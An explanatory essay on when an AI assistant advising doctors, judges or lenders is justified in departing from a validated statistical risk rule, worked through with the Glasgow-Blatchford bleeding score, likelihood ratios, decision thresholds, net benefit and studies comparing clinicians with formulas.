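# When an AI assistant should override a validated statistical rule with case details

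## What is a validated statistical rule, and what counts as overriding it?

A statistical rule, also called an actuarial tool or risk score, is a fixed procedure that turns a few recorded facts into a risk estimate or a recommendation. It is built and tested on past cases. Hospitals use such rules to help decide whom to admit, lenders to help decide which loans to approve, and courts to help decide whom to release before trial. A person usually makes the final decision and may override the rule. An override is a decision or recommendation that differs from what the rule would give if scored correctly.

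An AI assistant built on a language model can now advise the human who decides, drawing on both the rule's output and the whole case file. The file often holds facts that the rule doesn't use. The assistant must then choose whether to follow the rule or recommend something else because of one of those facts, as doctors, judges and loan officers have had to do for decades.

### Scoring one patient

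The Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates whether a person with bleeding in the upper gut will need hospital treatment. Its developers based it on data from 1,748 patients and published it in 2000 (Orpen-Palmer and Stanley, 2023, *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding*). It requires only a brief history, a pulse and blood pressure reading, and routine blood tests, so staff can work it out soon after the patient arrives, before an endoscopy (passing a camera into the stomach).

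Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department after passing black, tarry stools (melaena), a sign of digested blood. The point values below are from *Acute Myocardial Injury in Patients Presenting With Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Abbas, Shahid and colleagues, 2026).

| Input | His value | How the rule scores it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea | 5.4 mmol/L | 0 below 6.5, rising in steps to 6 above 25 | 0 |
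| Haemoglobin (men) | 13.6 g/dL | 0 from 13; 1 from 12; 3 from 10; 6 below 10 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 126 mm Hg | 0 from 110, rising in steps to 3 below 90 | 0 |
| Pulse | 84 per minute | 1 from 100 upward | 0 |
| Melaena | Yes | 1 if present | 1 |
| Fainting (syncope) | None recorded | 2 if present | 0 |
| Liver disease | No | 2 if present | 0 |
| Heart failure | No | 2 if present | 0 |
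| Total | | Possible range 0 to 23 | 1 |

Women have a different haemoglobin scale, which makes sex a ninth input.

A total of 1 means little without data on what happened to earlier patients. *Comparison of risk scoring systems for patients presenting with upper gastrointestinal bleeding* (Stanley, Laine and colleagues, 2017) covered 3,012 patients at six hospitals on four continents. Of these, 45% needed a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or died within 30 days. This is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurs in a defined group. Among the 564 patients who scored 0 or 1, the rate was 3.4%, which is the rule's best estimate for the man with melaena.

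Deciding whether to send the man home takes a decision threshold as well as his estimated risk of 3.4%. The threshold is the risk level at which the preferred action changes, and it depends on how bad it is to send home a patient who then needs treatment, compared with filling a bed with a patient who needs nothing. The American *ACG Clinical Guideline* (2021) suggests that patients scoring 0 or 1 may go home with outpatient follow-up. In the United Kingdom, NICE, a public body that advises the health service, recommends considering early discharge at a score of 0. With a score of 1, the man meets the American cut-off but not the British one, though his risk is the same in both countries. Orpen-Palmer and Stanley describe a study of 2,305 patients in which a cut-off of 0 cleared only 22% of the patients who went on to have no adverse outcome, while cut-offs of 1 or 2 cleared 40% to 49% of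 them. The investigators chose 1 because they judged the rate of adverse outcomes at 2 too high.

Rules in other fields are built in much the same way. A credit score combines facts such as missed payments and existing debts to rank borrowers by their chance of default. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult at bail hearings, uses nine facts, among them the defendant's age and past failures to appear. The National Early Warning Score, used on hospital wards and at triage desks, adds points for breathing rate, oxygen level, pulse and other signs to identify patients who may deteriorate. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early example from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board, marked prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the marks. One of the 68 men with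 at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Many fixed procedures are not statistical rules. Recht gives the example of eligibility for a tax credit, which follows mechanically from income and expenses. The procedure makes no prediction that anyone could check against outcomes.

### What validation establishes

Validating a rule means comparing its estimates with what actually happened to people. Internal validation uses the population that supplied the data for building the rule, while external validation uses other people, from a different place or a later period. External validation matters because a rule often looks excellent on the data used to develop it and noticeably worse on new data, as Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*.

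Validation studies usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Good performance on one outcome does not guarantee good performance on another. Stanley and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score when the outcome was treatment or death, and 0.64 when it was death alone. Among low scorers, 0.4% died, but across the whole scale the score was only modestly better than chance at separating patients who died from those who survived.

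The AUC measures only how well a rule ranks people by risk. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the people to whom a rule assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten should have the outcome. A rule can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a rule that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, using data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. EuroSCORE would still have worked reasonably well in 2011 for comparing two patients, but a surgeon who refused to operate above a fixed risk would have turned away many people because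 the rule overstated their risk.

A rule is also validated only for the kind of patients it was tested on. Stanley and colleagues excluded patients who began to bleed while in hospital for something else, so the 3.4% figure isn't reliable for a patient who starts bleeding on a surgical ward. Jalloh, Sokhal and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Performance of Five Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding Prognostication Scores*, tested the same score on 1,003 British inpatients, all of whom had an endoscopy, and found an AUC of 0.713 for death in hospital. Among the 107 whose bleeding came from swollen veins, usually a result of liver disease, the AUC was 0.565. That subgroup is small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using the score for such patients.

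Collins and colleagues consider it unhelpful to call a model "validated" just because someone has run a validation study. Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that no model is ever permanently validated, since patients and methods of measurement differ between places and change over time. The word is still convenient, so long as it means that a rule has recently done well in tests on people and outcomes similar to those at hand.

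A rule that passes all these tests may still fail to improve decisions. For example, an accurate score doesn't improve admission decisions in a hospital that admits everyone regardless of their score. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats whether a rule improves decisions as a separate question, which it calls clinical utility.

Even a thoroughly validated rule gives identical scores to patients with identical inputs. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 emergency patients by the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score and obtained 669 groups. No rule that uses only those inputs can distinguish between patients in the same group, but physicians, who see more than the inputs, apparently sometimes can.

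### The broken leg

The best-known illustration of this limit comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90%.

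A case detail is a fact about the individual case that is not among the rule's inputs, such as the professor's broken leg. Case details that the decision maker or assistant can see are private information, even if they predict nothing, as with the colour of the professor's coat. A detail's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among cases with the outcome than among cases without it. If a detail is present in 30% of patients who need treatment and 10% of those who don't, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the detail does not help predict the outcome. For a broken leg as a predictor of a trip to the cinema, the ratio is close to zero.

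Meehl did not think the example justified overriding the table in general. He had collected studies in which statistical rules matched or beat clinicians, and later reviews agreed with him. Recht cites one by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were substantially ahead in fewer than 6%. Meehl's answer to clinicians who insist that a patient is different was to count how often they are right when they say so.

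Recht argues that statistical rules beat clinicians almost by definition. If both have the same data and are scored on their average success, the best possible prediction for each person is the outcome rate among people with the same data. The argument is sound under that condition, but an assistant that reads the whole file has more data than the rule uses, so the argument cannot settle whether overriding the rule helps. The reviews cannot settle it either, because they compare a clinician's predictions with a rule's across all cases and do not isolate the cases in which someone saw the rule's answer and rejected it. The remaining option is Meehl's method of counting.

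### Four acts that people confuse

To count overrides, we have to know which decisions are overrides. Suppose the man with melaena is admitted to a hospital that sends home patients who score 0 or 1. This could have happened in at least four ways.

An ambulance note may record that the patient fainted in his bathroom, while the fainting box on the triage form is blank. Fainting adds 2 points, so his correct score is 3. An assistant that finds the note and recommends admission is correcting an input, not overriding the rule, because the rule no longer recommends discharge at that score.

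The boundary is less clear when an input is a matter of opinion. One item in the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, is whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. Van Calster and colleagues report that assessors' agreement on this item has a kappa of only 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor who changes the answer may be correcting the score or indirectly overriding it, and the form will not show which.

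Alternatively, the file may show that he takes a blood-thinning drug, which the score does not include, and the assistant may conclude that his risk is nearer 10% than 3.4%. If it recommends admission as a result, it has made an upward override, which treats the case as riskier than its score indicates. A downward override treats the case as less risky. If he had scored 2 because his pulse was 104, and the nurse had noted that he had just run in from the car park, discounting the pulse would be a downward override, since the reading was accurate. A revised estimate that stays on the same side of the threshold does not change the recommendation, so it is not an override.

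A third possibility is that everyone accepts the 3.4%, but the doctor thinks it is too high a risk for this man, who lives alone two hours from the nearest hospital. A doctor who changes the decision threshold for one patient is overriding the rule, but if the hospital changes it for all patients, the rule itself has changed and staff who apply the new cut-off are not overriding it. An institution can also include such circumstances in the rule beforehand, as a triage protocol from the University of New Mexico does. At a score of 2, it allows discharge, after specialist advice, for stable patients who meet several conditions, including social support and access to a medical facility. A doctor there who keeps a patient in hospital because either is missing is following the protocol.

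Finally, the patient may also have pneumonia and need a hospital bed for that, or another patient who scores 7 may refuse admission. These decisions override the rule for reasons other than risk, and nobody making them claims that the score is wrong about bleeding. In court and in lending, many such reasons come from the law, which also limits who may act on them.

Guidance often treats these acts as one. A summary of the American recommendations in MDedge, a medical news outlet, advises that triage decisions take account of age, other illnesses and the reliability of follow-up. Age and illness might change the risk estimate, while unreliable follow-up mostly makes a mistake more harmful. A hospital log that reads "score 1, admitted" doesn't show which kind of reason led to the admission, although only a claim about risk can be checked by seeing whether such patients needed treatment more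 often than the score implied.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Even a claim about risk may be impossible to check, because the decision can prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. Alur and colleagues describe this problem, called selective labels, as past human decisions leaving some historical outcomes unobserved.

Suppose a bail tool rates a defendant as low risk, but a judge detains him because of a remark in the police report. Because he is in jail, nobody can learn whether he would have appeared for his hearing, or whether the remark was a real sign of risk. Similarly, if a loan officer rejects an applicant whom the scoring model would have approved, there is no loan to repay or default on, so the refusal never shows up as a mistake.

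Downward overrides are easier to check than upward ones. When a judge releases a defendant whom the tool rated as high risk, the court soon finds out whether he comes back. An upward override that ends in detention or refusal leaves almost no evidence of whether it was right. A judge or an assistant that made only upward overrides could therefore be wrong for years without the data showing it.

Hospitals are better placed, since staff can see whether a patient they admitted went on to need a transfusion. But Van Calster and colleagues point out that when good treatment prevents the event the rule predicted, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

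### What the assistant can do

An assistant can take a smaller or larger part in such a decision. For the man on blood thinners, it can simply report that he scores 1 point, that the group risk at that score is 3.4%, and that the American guideline permits discharge. It can also flag that the score leaves out the drug and let the doctor decide how much weight to give it. It can go further and propose a revised estimate with reasons, or further still and recommend admission. Reporting and flagging are not overrides, though a flag may well lead a doctor to make one. Recommending admission is an override by the assistant, and so is a revised estimate if it crosses the threshold and the assistant advises acting on it.

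The human still makes the final decision, which can differ from the assistant's recommendation. The doctor may send the patient home as the rule suggests after the assistant has recommended an override, or admit him after the assistant has recommended following the rule. If the record includes only the final decision, no one can tell whose judgement was better.

What counts as private information can also change. Recht observes that language models can now process electronic health records, so more data now count as machine-readable. If an assistant can find blood thinners in thousands of old files, statisticians can test whether the drug predicts outcomes and, if it does, add it to the next version of the score. Recommending admission because of the drug would then be part of applying the score correctly.

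## When does a case detail justify departing from the rule?

A case detail justifies an override when it moves the best estimate of the risk across the decision threshold. To know whether it does, we need to measure how well the detail predicts the outcome among people with the same score, and allow for the chance that the detail is false or irrelevant.

### "This one is different"

Psychologists were arguing about group rates and individual cases in the 1940s. Gordon Allport objected to the inference that, because 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the delinquent was certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his life. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who answered similar objections in medicine by arguing that if every patient is unique, past patients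 are no more useful to a doctor than to a statistician.

Meehl agreed more with Hill. He accepted that clinicians may notice things that a table leaves out, such as the professor's broken leg, but he wanted evidence that noticing them improves predictions. He proposed comparing the clinician with the table only when the clinician says that the case is different or that he is surer this time. If the clinician still does worse than the table on those cases, we should ignore him. His overall record doesn't show whether these judgments are reliable, because it may reflect cases where he and the table agreed.

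In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl argued that clinicians should very seldom depart from a formula unless the situation is as clear as a broken leg.

Meehl was cautious partly because extra information often did not help clinicians predict better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his summaries of two studies of first-year university students. In one, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers as well as an interview, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form completed by the student. The counsellors' predictions correlated with grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. In the other study, 14 counsellors interviewed and made predictions for 543 students, and 11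 of the counsellors were less accurate than the equation. Counsellors who knew the equation's answer before they predicted still tended to do worse than the equation alone, although this result was of borderline significance.

The counsellors in the second study were graduate students, and predicting college grades is very different from predicting bleeding or bail outcomes. But both studies show that having more information than the rule uses is not enough to outperform it.

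### Why averages favour the rule

Recht's claim that rules beat clinicians almost by definition rests on a short proof. Each person has recorded data x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster makes a prediction p for each person, and a scoring function S(p, y), agreed in advance, measures how good the prediction was. The forecaster's result is the average of S over everyone.

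People with the same data must get the same prediction, since the forecaster has no way to tell them apart. If q is the share of such a group who have the outcome, the group's average score is:

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The group enters this expression only through its outcome rate, q, so the best prediction depends only on q and the scoring function. A common scoring function is the Brier score, the squared gap between prediction and outcome, for which lower is better. The expression then becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's outcome rate.

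Suppose a hospital scores patients with serious infections on their breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure and age. Of 1,000 patients with identical inputs, 120 later need intensive care. A forecaster who gives each patient a 12% risk has an average Brier score of 0.1056. One who gives each patient 20% has a worse score, 0.112. Raising some patients' estimates and lowering others' on a hunch also makes the score worse, unless the hunch is related to the outcome.

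The proof assumes that the clinician and the actuary have the same data, that their predictions are scored by averages, and that future cases resemble past ones. Recht himself has moral objections to scoring by averages. He also notes that if future cases stop resembling past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict reliably.

An assistant that reads the patient's file may have information that the rule doesn't use, so the assumption of equal data no longer holds. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients take a drug that suppresses the immune system, and that 30 of them need intensive care, compared with 90 of the other 900. The best predictions are now 30% for patients on the drug and 10% for the rest, and the average Brier score falls to 0.102. The same proof applies within each group, so a predictor that can tell the groups apart has the advantage.

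### How far a detail moves the risk

The standard way to combine a score with a new fact uses odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk. A 12% risk is odds of 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. The formula is Bayes' rule:

new odds = odds from the rule × likelihood ratio of the detail

Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, write the likelihood ratio as a comparison of how common the detail is among people with and without the outcome. Their form makes explicit the important condition that both groups have the same values on the rule's inputs. In the invented example, the drug appears in the files of 30 of the 120 patients who needed intensive care (25%) and 70 of the 880 who did not (8%), a ratio of about 3.1. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.136 by this ratio gives odds of 0.43, or a risk of 30%.

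If the hospital moves patients to a monitored bed at a risk of 30%, the drug is just strong enough to change the decision. To do that, a detail must have a ratio equal to the odds at the threshold divided by the odds from the rule, which depends heavily on the starting risk.

| Risk from the rule | Likelihood ratio needed to reach a 30% threshold | Direction of override |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.9 or more | Upward |
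| 12% | 3.1 or more | Upward |
| 25% | 1.3 or more | Upward |
| 40% | Below 0.64 | Downward |
| 60% | Below 0.29 | Downward |
| 80% | Below 0.11 | Downward |

A weak detail can change the treatment decision for a patient who is already near the threshold, but a patient at 3% risk needs a much stronger one. In *What does my patient's coronary artery calcium score mean?*, Pletcher, Tice and colleagues (2004) give examples using a scan that measures calcium in the arteries of the heart. A 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure and high cholesterol had a 15% risk of heart disease over ten years by a standard formula. A calcium score of zero would lower that to 6–9%, and a score above 400 would raise it to 34–51%. They estimated that the scan had about a 64% chance of changing her treatment. For a 40-year-old smoker at 3%, almost any likely result would leave her risk at 5% or less, and they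 suggested that a doctor might skip the scan. An assistant can use the same reasoning to decide which details are worth looking for.

The absence of a detail is also evidence. In the invented example, patients who don't take the drug have a risk of 10%, not 12%. An assistant that raised the estimate to 30% for patients on the drug but left everyone else at 12% would predict 138 intensive care cases among the 1,000 patients, instead of the actual 120. Pletcher and colleagues avoided this mistake by requiring that the average risk after the scan, weighted by the probability of each result, equal the risk before it.

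People also find it hard to do this weighing in their heads. In another study that Pollock excerpts from Meehl's book, skilled judges read interviews and rated specific factors in each case. A crude index of those ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47, but the judges' overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity. The sample is small, but the result suggests that it may work better to have a reader find the details and a formula combine them.

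### Details that the score has already counted

The likelihood ratio has to come from people with the same inputs because many striking details repeat information already in the score. Suppose a nurse writes that the infected patient is "gasping and can't finish a sentence". Across the whole hospital, such notes might be four times as common among patients who later need intensive care. If the assistant multiplied the rule's odds by 4, the patient's risk would rise from 12% to 35%, and the assistant would recommend a monitored bed. But the rule already includes breathing rate and oxygen level. Among patients with the same values for both, such notes might be only 1.1 times as common in those who later need intensive care, which would raise the risk only to 13%.

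The same detail can raise the risk estimate for one person and lower it for another. Pletcher and colleagues observe that a calcium score of 50 is unusually high for a 40-year-old woman without other risk factors and unusually low for a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure. Her risk is therefore higher than the standard formula indicates, and his is lower.

Details can also overlap with one another. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a patient with pain, swelling and redness in one knee. All three may be signs of the same inflammation, so a program that treats them as independent clues will be too confident. Each new finding should count only for what it adds to the earlier ones.

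Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, studied the same problem in trial evidence. If one witness says that the defendant was at the scene and another found the defendant's coat there, the coat adds little for anyone who believes the first witness. In their experiments, people gave redundant testimony too much weight when they judged a large body of evidence as a whole, but not when they assessed the logical steps of the same evidence one at a time. The result concerns people, but it is a reason to ask an assistant to assess each detail separately, including how far the score already accounts for it.

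New information about a case may not improve a prediction. *Incorporating Known Genetic Variants Does Not Improve the Accuracy of PSA Testing* used the odds formula to test whether genetic information helps identify men with high-risk prostate cancer when doctors already know their age and their level of PSA, a protein in the blood. It found no gain in accuracy. By contrast, *Zero Calcium Score as a Filter for Further Testing* covered 146 patients admitted to hospital with chest pain. A calcium score of zero occurred in 5 of the 60 patients with obstructed arteries and 46 of the 86 without, a likelihood ratio of 0.16. A zero score still predicted healthy arteries after adjustment for a clinical model, and adding it to the model raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.82.

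If an assistant sees the score before forming a general impression of a case, that impression can also repeat the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an ideal decision maker who sees both a human judgement and a model's prediction, knows how informative each is, and chooses between them. The ideal decision maker's performance is an upper limit on how well a real person could choose. Estimating that limit requires human and model decisions made independently on the same cases.

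### What the two errors cost

So far the threshold of 30% has been a given. It comes from comparing two harms. Let M be the harm of leaving someone on an ordinary ward who then deteriorates, compared with having moved them in time, and let F be the harm of using a monitored bed for someone who didn't need it. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm of doing nothing is p × M, and the expected harm of moving the patient is (1 − p) × F. The two are equal when:

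p = F / (F + M)

Above this risk, moving the patient is the better choice. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The ratio of harms can also be calculated from the threshold. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% but not below it treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Similarly, a 30% threshold for moving a patient treats a missed case as about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted bed.

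The same costs provide a test for overrides. Decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a model improves decisions, uses a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. An upward override adds a true positive if the patient turns out to have the outcome and a false positive otherwise. If a class of upward overrides contains a patients with the outcome and b without it, net benefit rises only if a is greater than b × t / (1 − t). This is the break-even test, and it is equivalent to requiring that the class's outcome rate, a / (a + b), exceed t. A class of downward overrides raises net benefit only if its outcome rate is below t.

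An assistant can have real predictive information and still be wrong to override the rule. Suppose it recommends a monitored bed for 100 patients whom the rule puts at 12%, and 25 of them turn out to need intensive care. That is about twice the rate the rule predicted, so the assistant has clearly detected risk that the rule missed. But if a wasted bed counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed case as a loss of 2.33, the overrides prevent 58 units of loss and cause 75. If 34 patients had needed intensive care, the overrides would have prevented 79 units and caused 66. In the first case, the assistant should have reported a higher risk without recommending a different decision.

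Meehl's comparison of hit rates fits the special case in which the two errors are equally bad. The threshold is then 50%, and upward overrides improve decisions when they are right more often than wrong. In most hospital and court decisions, one error is worse than the other, so counting correct calls can favour the approach that does more harm.

Whether overrides pass the test depends on how we group them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 upward overrides because of the drug, of which 40 prove right, and another 100 because the patient "looks frail", of which 24 prove right. Together, 32% prove right and the group passes, but the frailty overrides do harm and the assistant would do better without them. Small groups also make the rate uncertain. If 8 of 20 overrides prove right, the observed rate is 40%, but the data are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%.

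The outcome rate in the test is the rate that would have occurred without the override. Later records may understate that rate if a monitored bed prevented the outcome in some patients, or may not show it at all if a court detained the defendant.

### When the detail may be false or irrelevant

A case file contains reports of facts, and some of those reports are wrong. Schum and Martin insist on separating a witness's statement that an event happened from the event itself. The statement's likelihood ratio depends on the witness's credibility as well as on what the event would prove.

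Suppose the only evidence that the patient takes the immune-suppressing drug is an old medication list. Such lists show the drug for 90% of patients who take it and, because some entries are out of date, for 5% of those who don't. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives the general formula, which weights each state of the facts by how likely the report would be in that state. Among patients who need intensive care, 25% take the drug, so the list would show it for 0.9 × 25% + 0.05 × 75%, or 26%. Among the others, 8% take it, and the list would show it for 12%. The ratio for the entry is therefore about 2.2, compared with 3.1 for the drug itself, and the patient's risk is 23%. If confirmed use of the drug would only just have justified an override, the list entry is not enough to justify it.

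False entries weaken the list as evidence much more than missing entries do. If the list never included the drug by mistake, an entry would be as informative as knowing that the patient takes the drug, even though the list missed 10% of the patients who take it. With a 5% rate of false entries, however, even a fact that would be decisive if known for certain is not decisive when it comes from the list. Suppose that every patient on the drug went on to need intensive care, and that these patients made up a quarter of all those who needed it. An entry would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 5, because 5% of the patients who did not need intensive care would still be listed as taking the drug. The same calculation should include the assistant's own misreadings of a file.

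The risk estimate also depends on what an assistant means when it reports that it is "80% sure" of a fact. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) compares two interpretations. Under Jeffrey's rule, 80% is the probability that the patient takes the drug after all the evidence has been considered. The risk is then 80% of 30% plus 20% of 10%, or 26%. Under virtual evidence, 80% describes only the strength of the report, meaning that the report is four times as likely if the patient takes the drug as if not. Since only 10% of patients with this score take it, the probability that this patient does rises to 31%, and the risk is 16%. The paper's experiments show that confusing such interpretations can change the results dramatically, so a hospital would have to tell the assistant which one to use.

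A true detail may still be irrelevant. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that patients on the drug have a 30% risk and a 50% chance that the drug makes no difference, its estimate should be about 21%. Even with data, people tend to overestimate how much a new fact matters. Nieboer and colleagues added a new marker, the Prostate Health Index, to a prostate cancer calculator built on data from about 3,600 men in Rotterdam. They estimated the marker's effect at one of five other European sites, which had between 108 and 446 men each, and tested the updated calculator at the remaining four. The average AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74, so the marker was useful.

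But the full likelihood ratio method gave risks that were too extreme. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when high estimates are too high and low ones too low, averaged 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the original calculator at the same sites. A simpler method, which kept the old score as a single number and estimated only an overall correction, a weight for the old score and a weight for the marker, did better on average. Its slope averaged 0.96, although it ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 across sites. An assistant that judges a detail from general medical knowledge usually has less evidence than these investigators had, so it should adjust less than the raw ratio suggests.

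Often the best response to an uncertain detail is to check it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test before treating. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test between them, where it is worth its cost and risk. For the patient with the old medication list, a call to the pharmacy would change the risk estimate to either 30% or 10%. The call takes a few minutes, and the assistant can recommend it without overriding the rule.

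### Grounds for doubting a score

People give many reasons for rejecting a score, but most of the reasons about risk are one of four claims: the case includes a decisive fact, an input is missing or wrong, the case falls outside the population the rule was tested on, or the rule is out of date. Each claim requires different evidence.

A decisive fact, like the broken leg, makes the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible. Suppose a court's tool gives a defendant a high risk of missing a hearing, but he is serving a sentence for another offence and guards will bring him to court. It doesn't take a data set to see that the score no longer applies. The assistant does need proof that the fact is true and will still be true on the day of the hearing, since even a small chance of error is enough to stop it being decisive. It should also be able to explain why exceptions would be rare. "He seems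 committed to turning his life around" may be true, but plenty of people who seemed committed have missed hearings. Only counting how often such people attend can show how well that impression predicts attendance.

A wrong input only requires checking the original record and correcting the score. A missing input is harder, and Recht remarks that statisticians have no particularly effective methods for dealing with missing data. The assistant can calculate the score under each plausible value. If the recommendation stays the same, the gap doesn't matter, and if it differs, someone should obtain the missing value. However, the builders fitted the rule to data as staff recorded them. If triage nurses overlooked half of all fainting episodes in the original data, some patients who scored 0 for fainting had in fact fainted, and the published risk for low scores already includes them. An assistant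 that searches every file for fainting would measure the input differently than the builders did, so the hospital would need to check the rule's calibration again.

A case may also fall outside the population on which the rule was tested. An override then needs outcome data for similar people, ideally from a validation study. Unfamiliarity makes a score less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower, so it rarely justifies an override in either direction. Even a known difference in outcomes can overstate the correction needed. In the data that Nieboer and colleagues used, 24% of the men in Rotterdam had cancer, compared with 42% to 58% at the other sites. Men at the other sites also had higher PSA levels, which the calculator already counts, so an assistant should raise estimates there only by whatever difference remains among men with the same inputs.

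A stale rule was once accurate but no longer fits current patients or practice, as happened with EuroSCORE's predictions of death after heart surgery. Recht notes that technology companies retrain their models constantly, while medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. One patient's outcome can't show that a rule is stale, because someone with a 5% risk may die even if the rule is perfect. Detecting staleness requires comparing predicted and observed death rates over many recent cases. If the comparison shows that the rule overstates everyone's risk, the hospital should recalibrate it for everyone. If an assistant instead lowered the estimate only when it happened to think of the problem while reading a patient's file, it would treat patients with the same risk differently.

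## Do doctors and triage staff improve on clinical scores?

Most studies of clinical judgement compare a doctor working alone with a rule working alone, so they do not directly test overrides. A doctor who is less accurate than a score across all patients may still know something important about a few of them, and one who is just as accurate may have nothing to add because they rely on the same facts as the score.

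### Judgement instead of a rule

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known review of studies comparing clinicians with mechanical methods. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and they substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht quotes a figure of 46%, which is near the top of that range. Recht also cites a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues of predictions by mental health practitioners. Of 48 predictions, the statistical method did better on 52%, the clinician did better on 10%, and the two were about even on 38%.

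Recht describes an early comparison in which two prison psychiatrists in the 1920s judged whether men appearing before the Illinois parole board were likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. When they called a man a likely violator, the first psychiatrist was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. Ernest Burgess's count of favourable factors was also right 51% of the time, and it gave a prediction for every man. For men called unlikely to violate, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time and the count 86%. The count did better overall, but these figures don't show whether either psychiatrist would have improved on it by changing some of its predictions.

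Both reviews also have limits as a guide to medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, point out that such reviews often combine education, criminology and health care. These reviews also tend to report overall accuracy, which treats a missed diagnosis and a false alarm as equally bad. Sanders and colleagues looked only at diagnostic rules that had been tested on patients other than those used to build them. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons.

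Each of the 46 comparisons measured how many patients the doctor and the rule cleared, meaning classified as free of the disease, and how many of those patients had it. The share of missed diagnoses was similar in 36 comparisons. In nine of those 36, the rule cleared more patients, which is a real advantage. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms, so no rule beat the doctors on both measures.

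Sanders and colleagues think that different thresholds explain most of these differences. One study in their review used the Wells score on 607 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung. With a cut-off of 2, the score caught 79% of the clots and cleared 54% of the patients. With a cut-off of 4, it caught 59% and cleared 74%. The doctors caught 54% and cleared 73%, so their results look less cautious than the score's at a cut-off of 2 but similar at a cut-off of 4.

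A study of ankle injuries at an emergency department in Amsterdam produced one of the better results for doctors. Of 647 eligible patients, 41 had a clinically important fracture. Junior residents and the Ottawa ankle rules, a widely used checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, each missed one of the 41. The residents would have X-rayed 38% of the patients, while following the checklist would have meant X-raying 76%. When small fractures that needed only tape or a bandage are included, the residents missed 13 of 74 fractures and the checklist missed 8.

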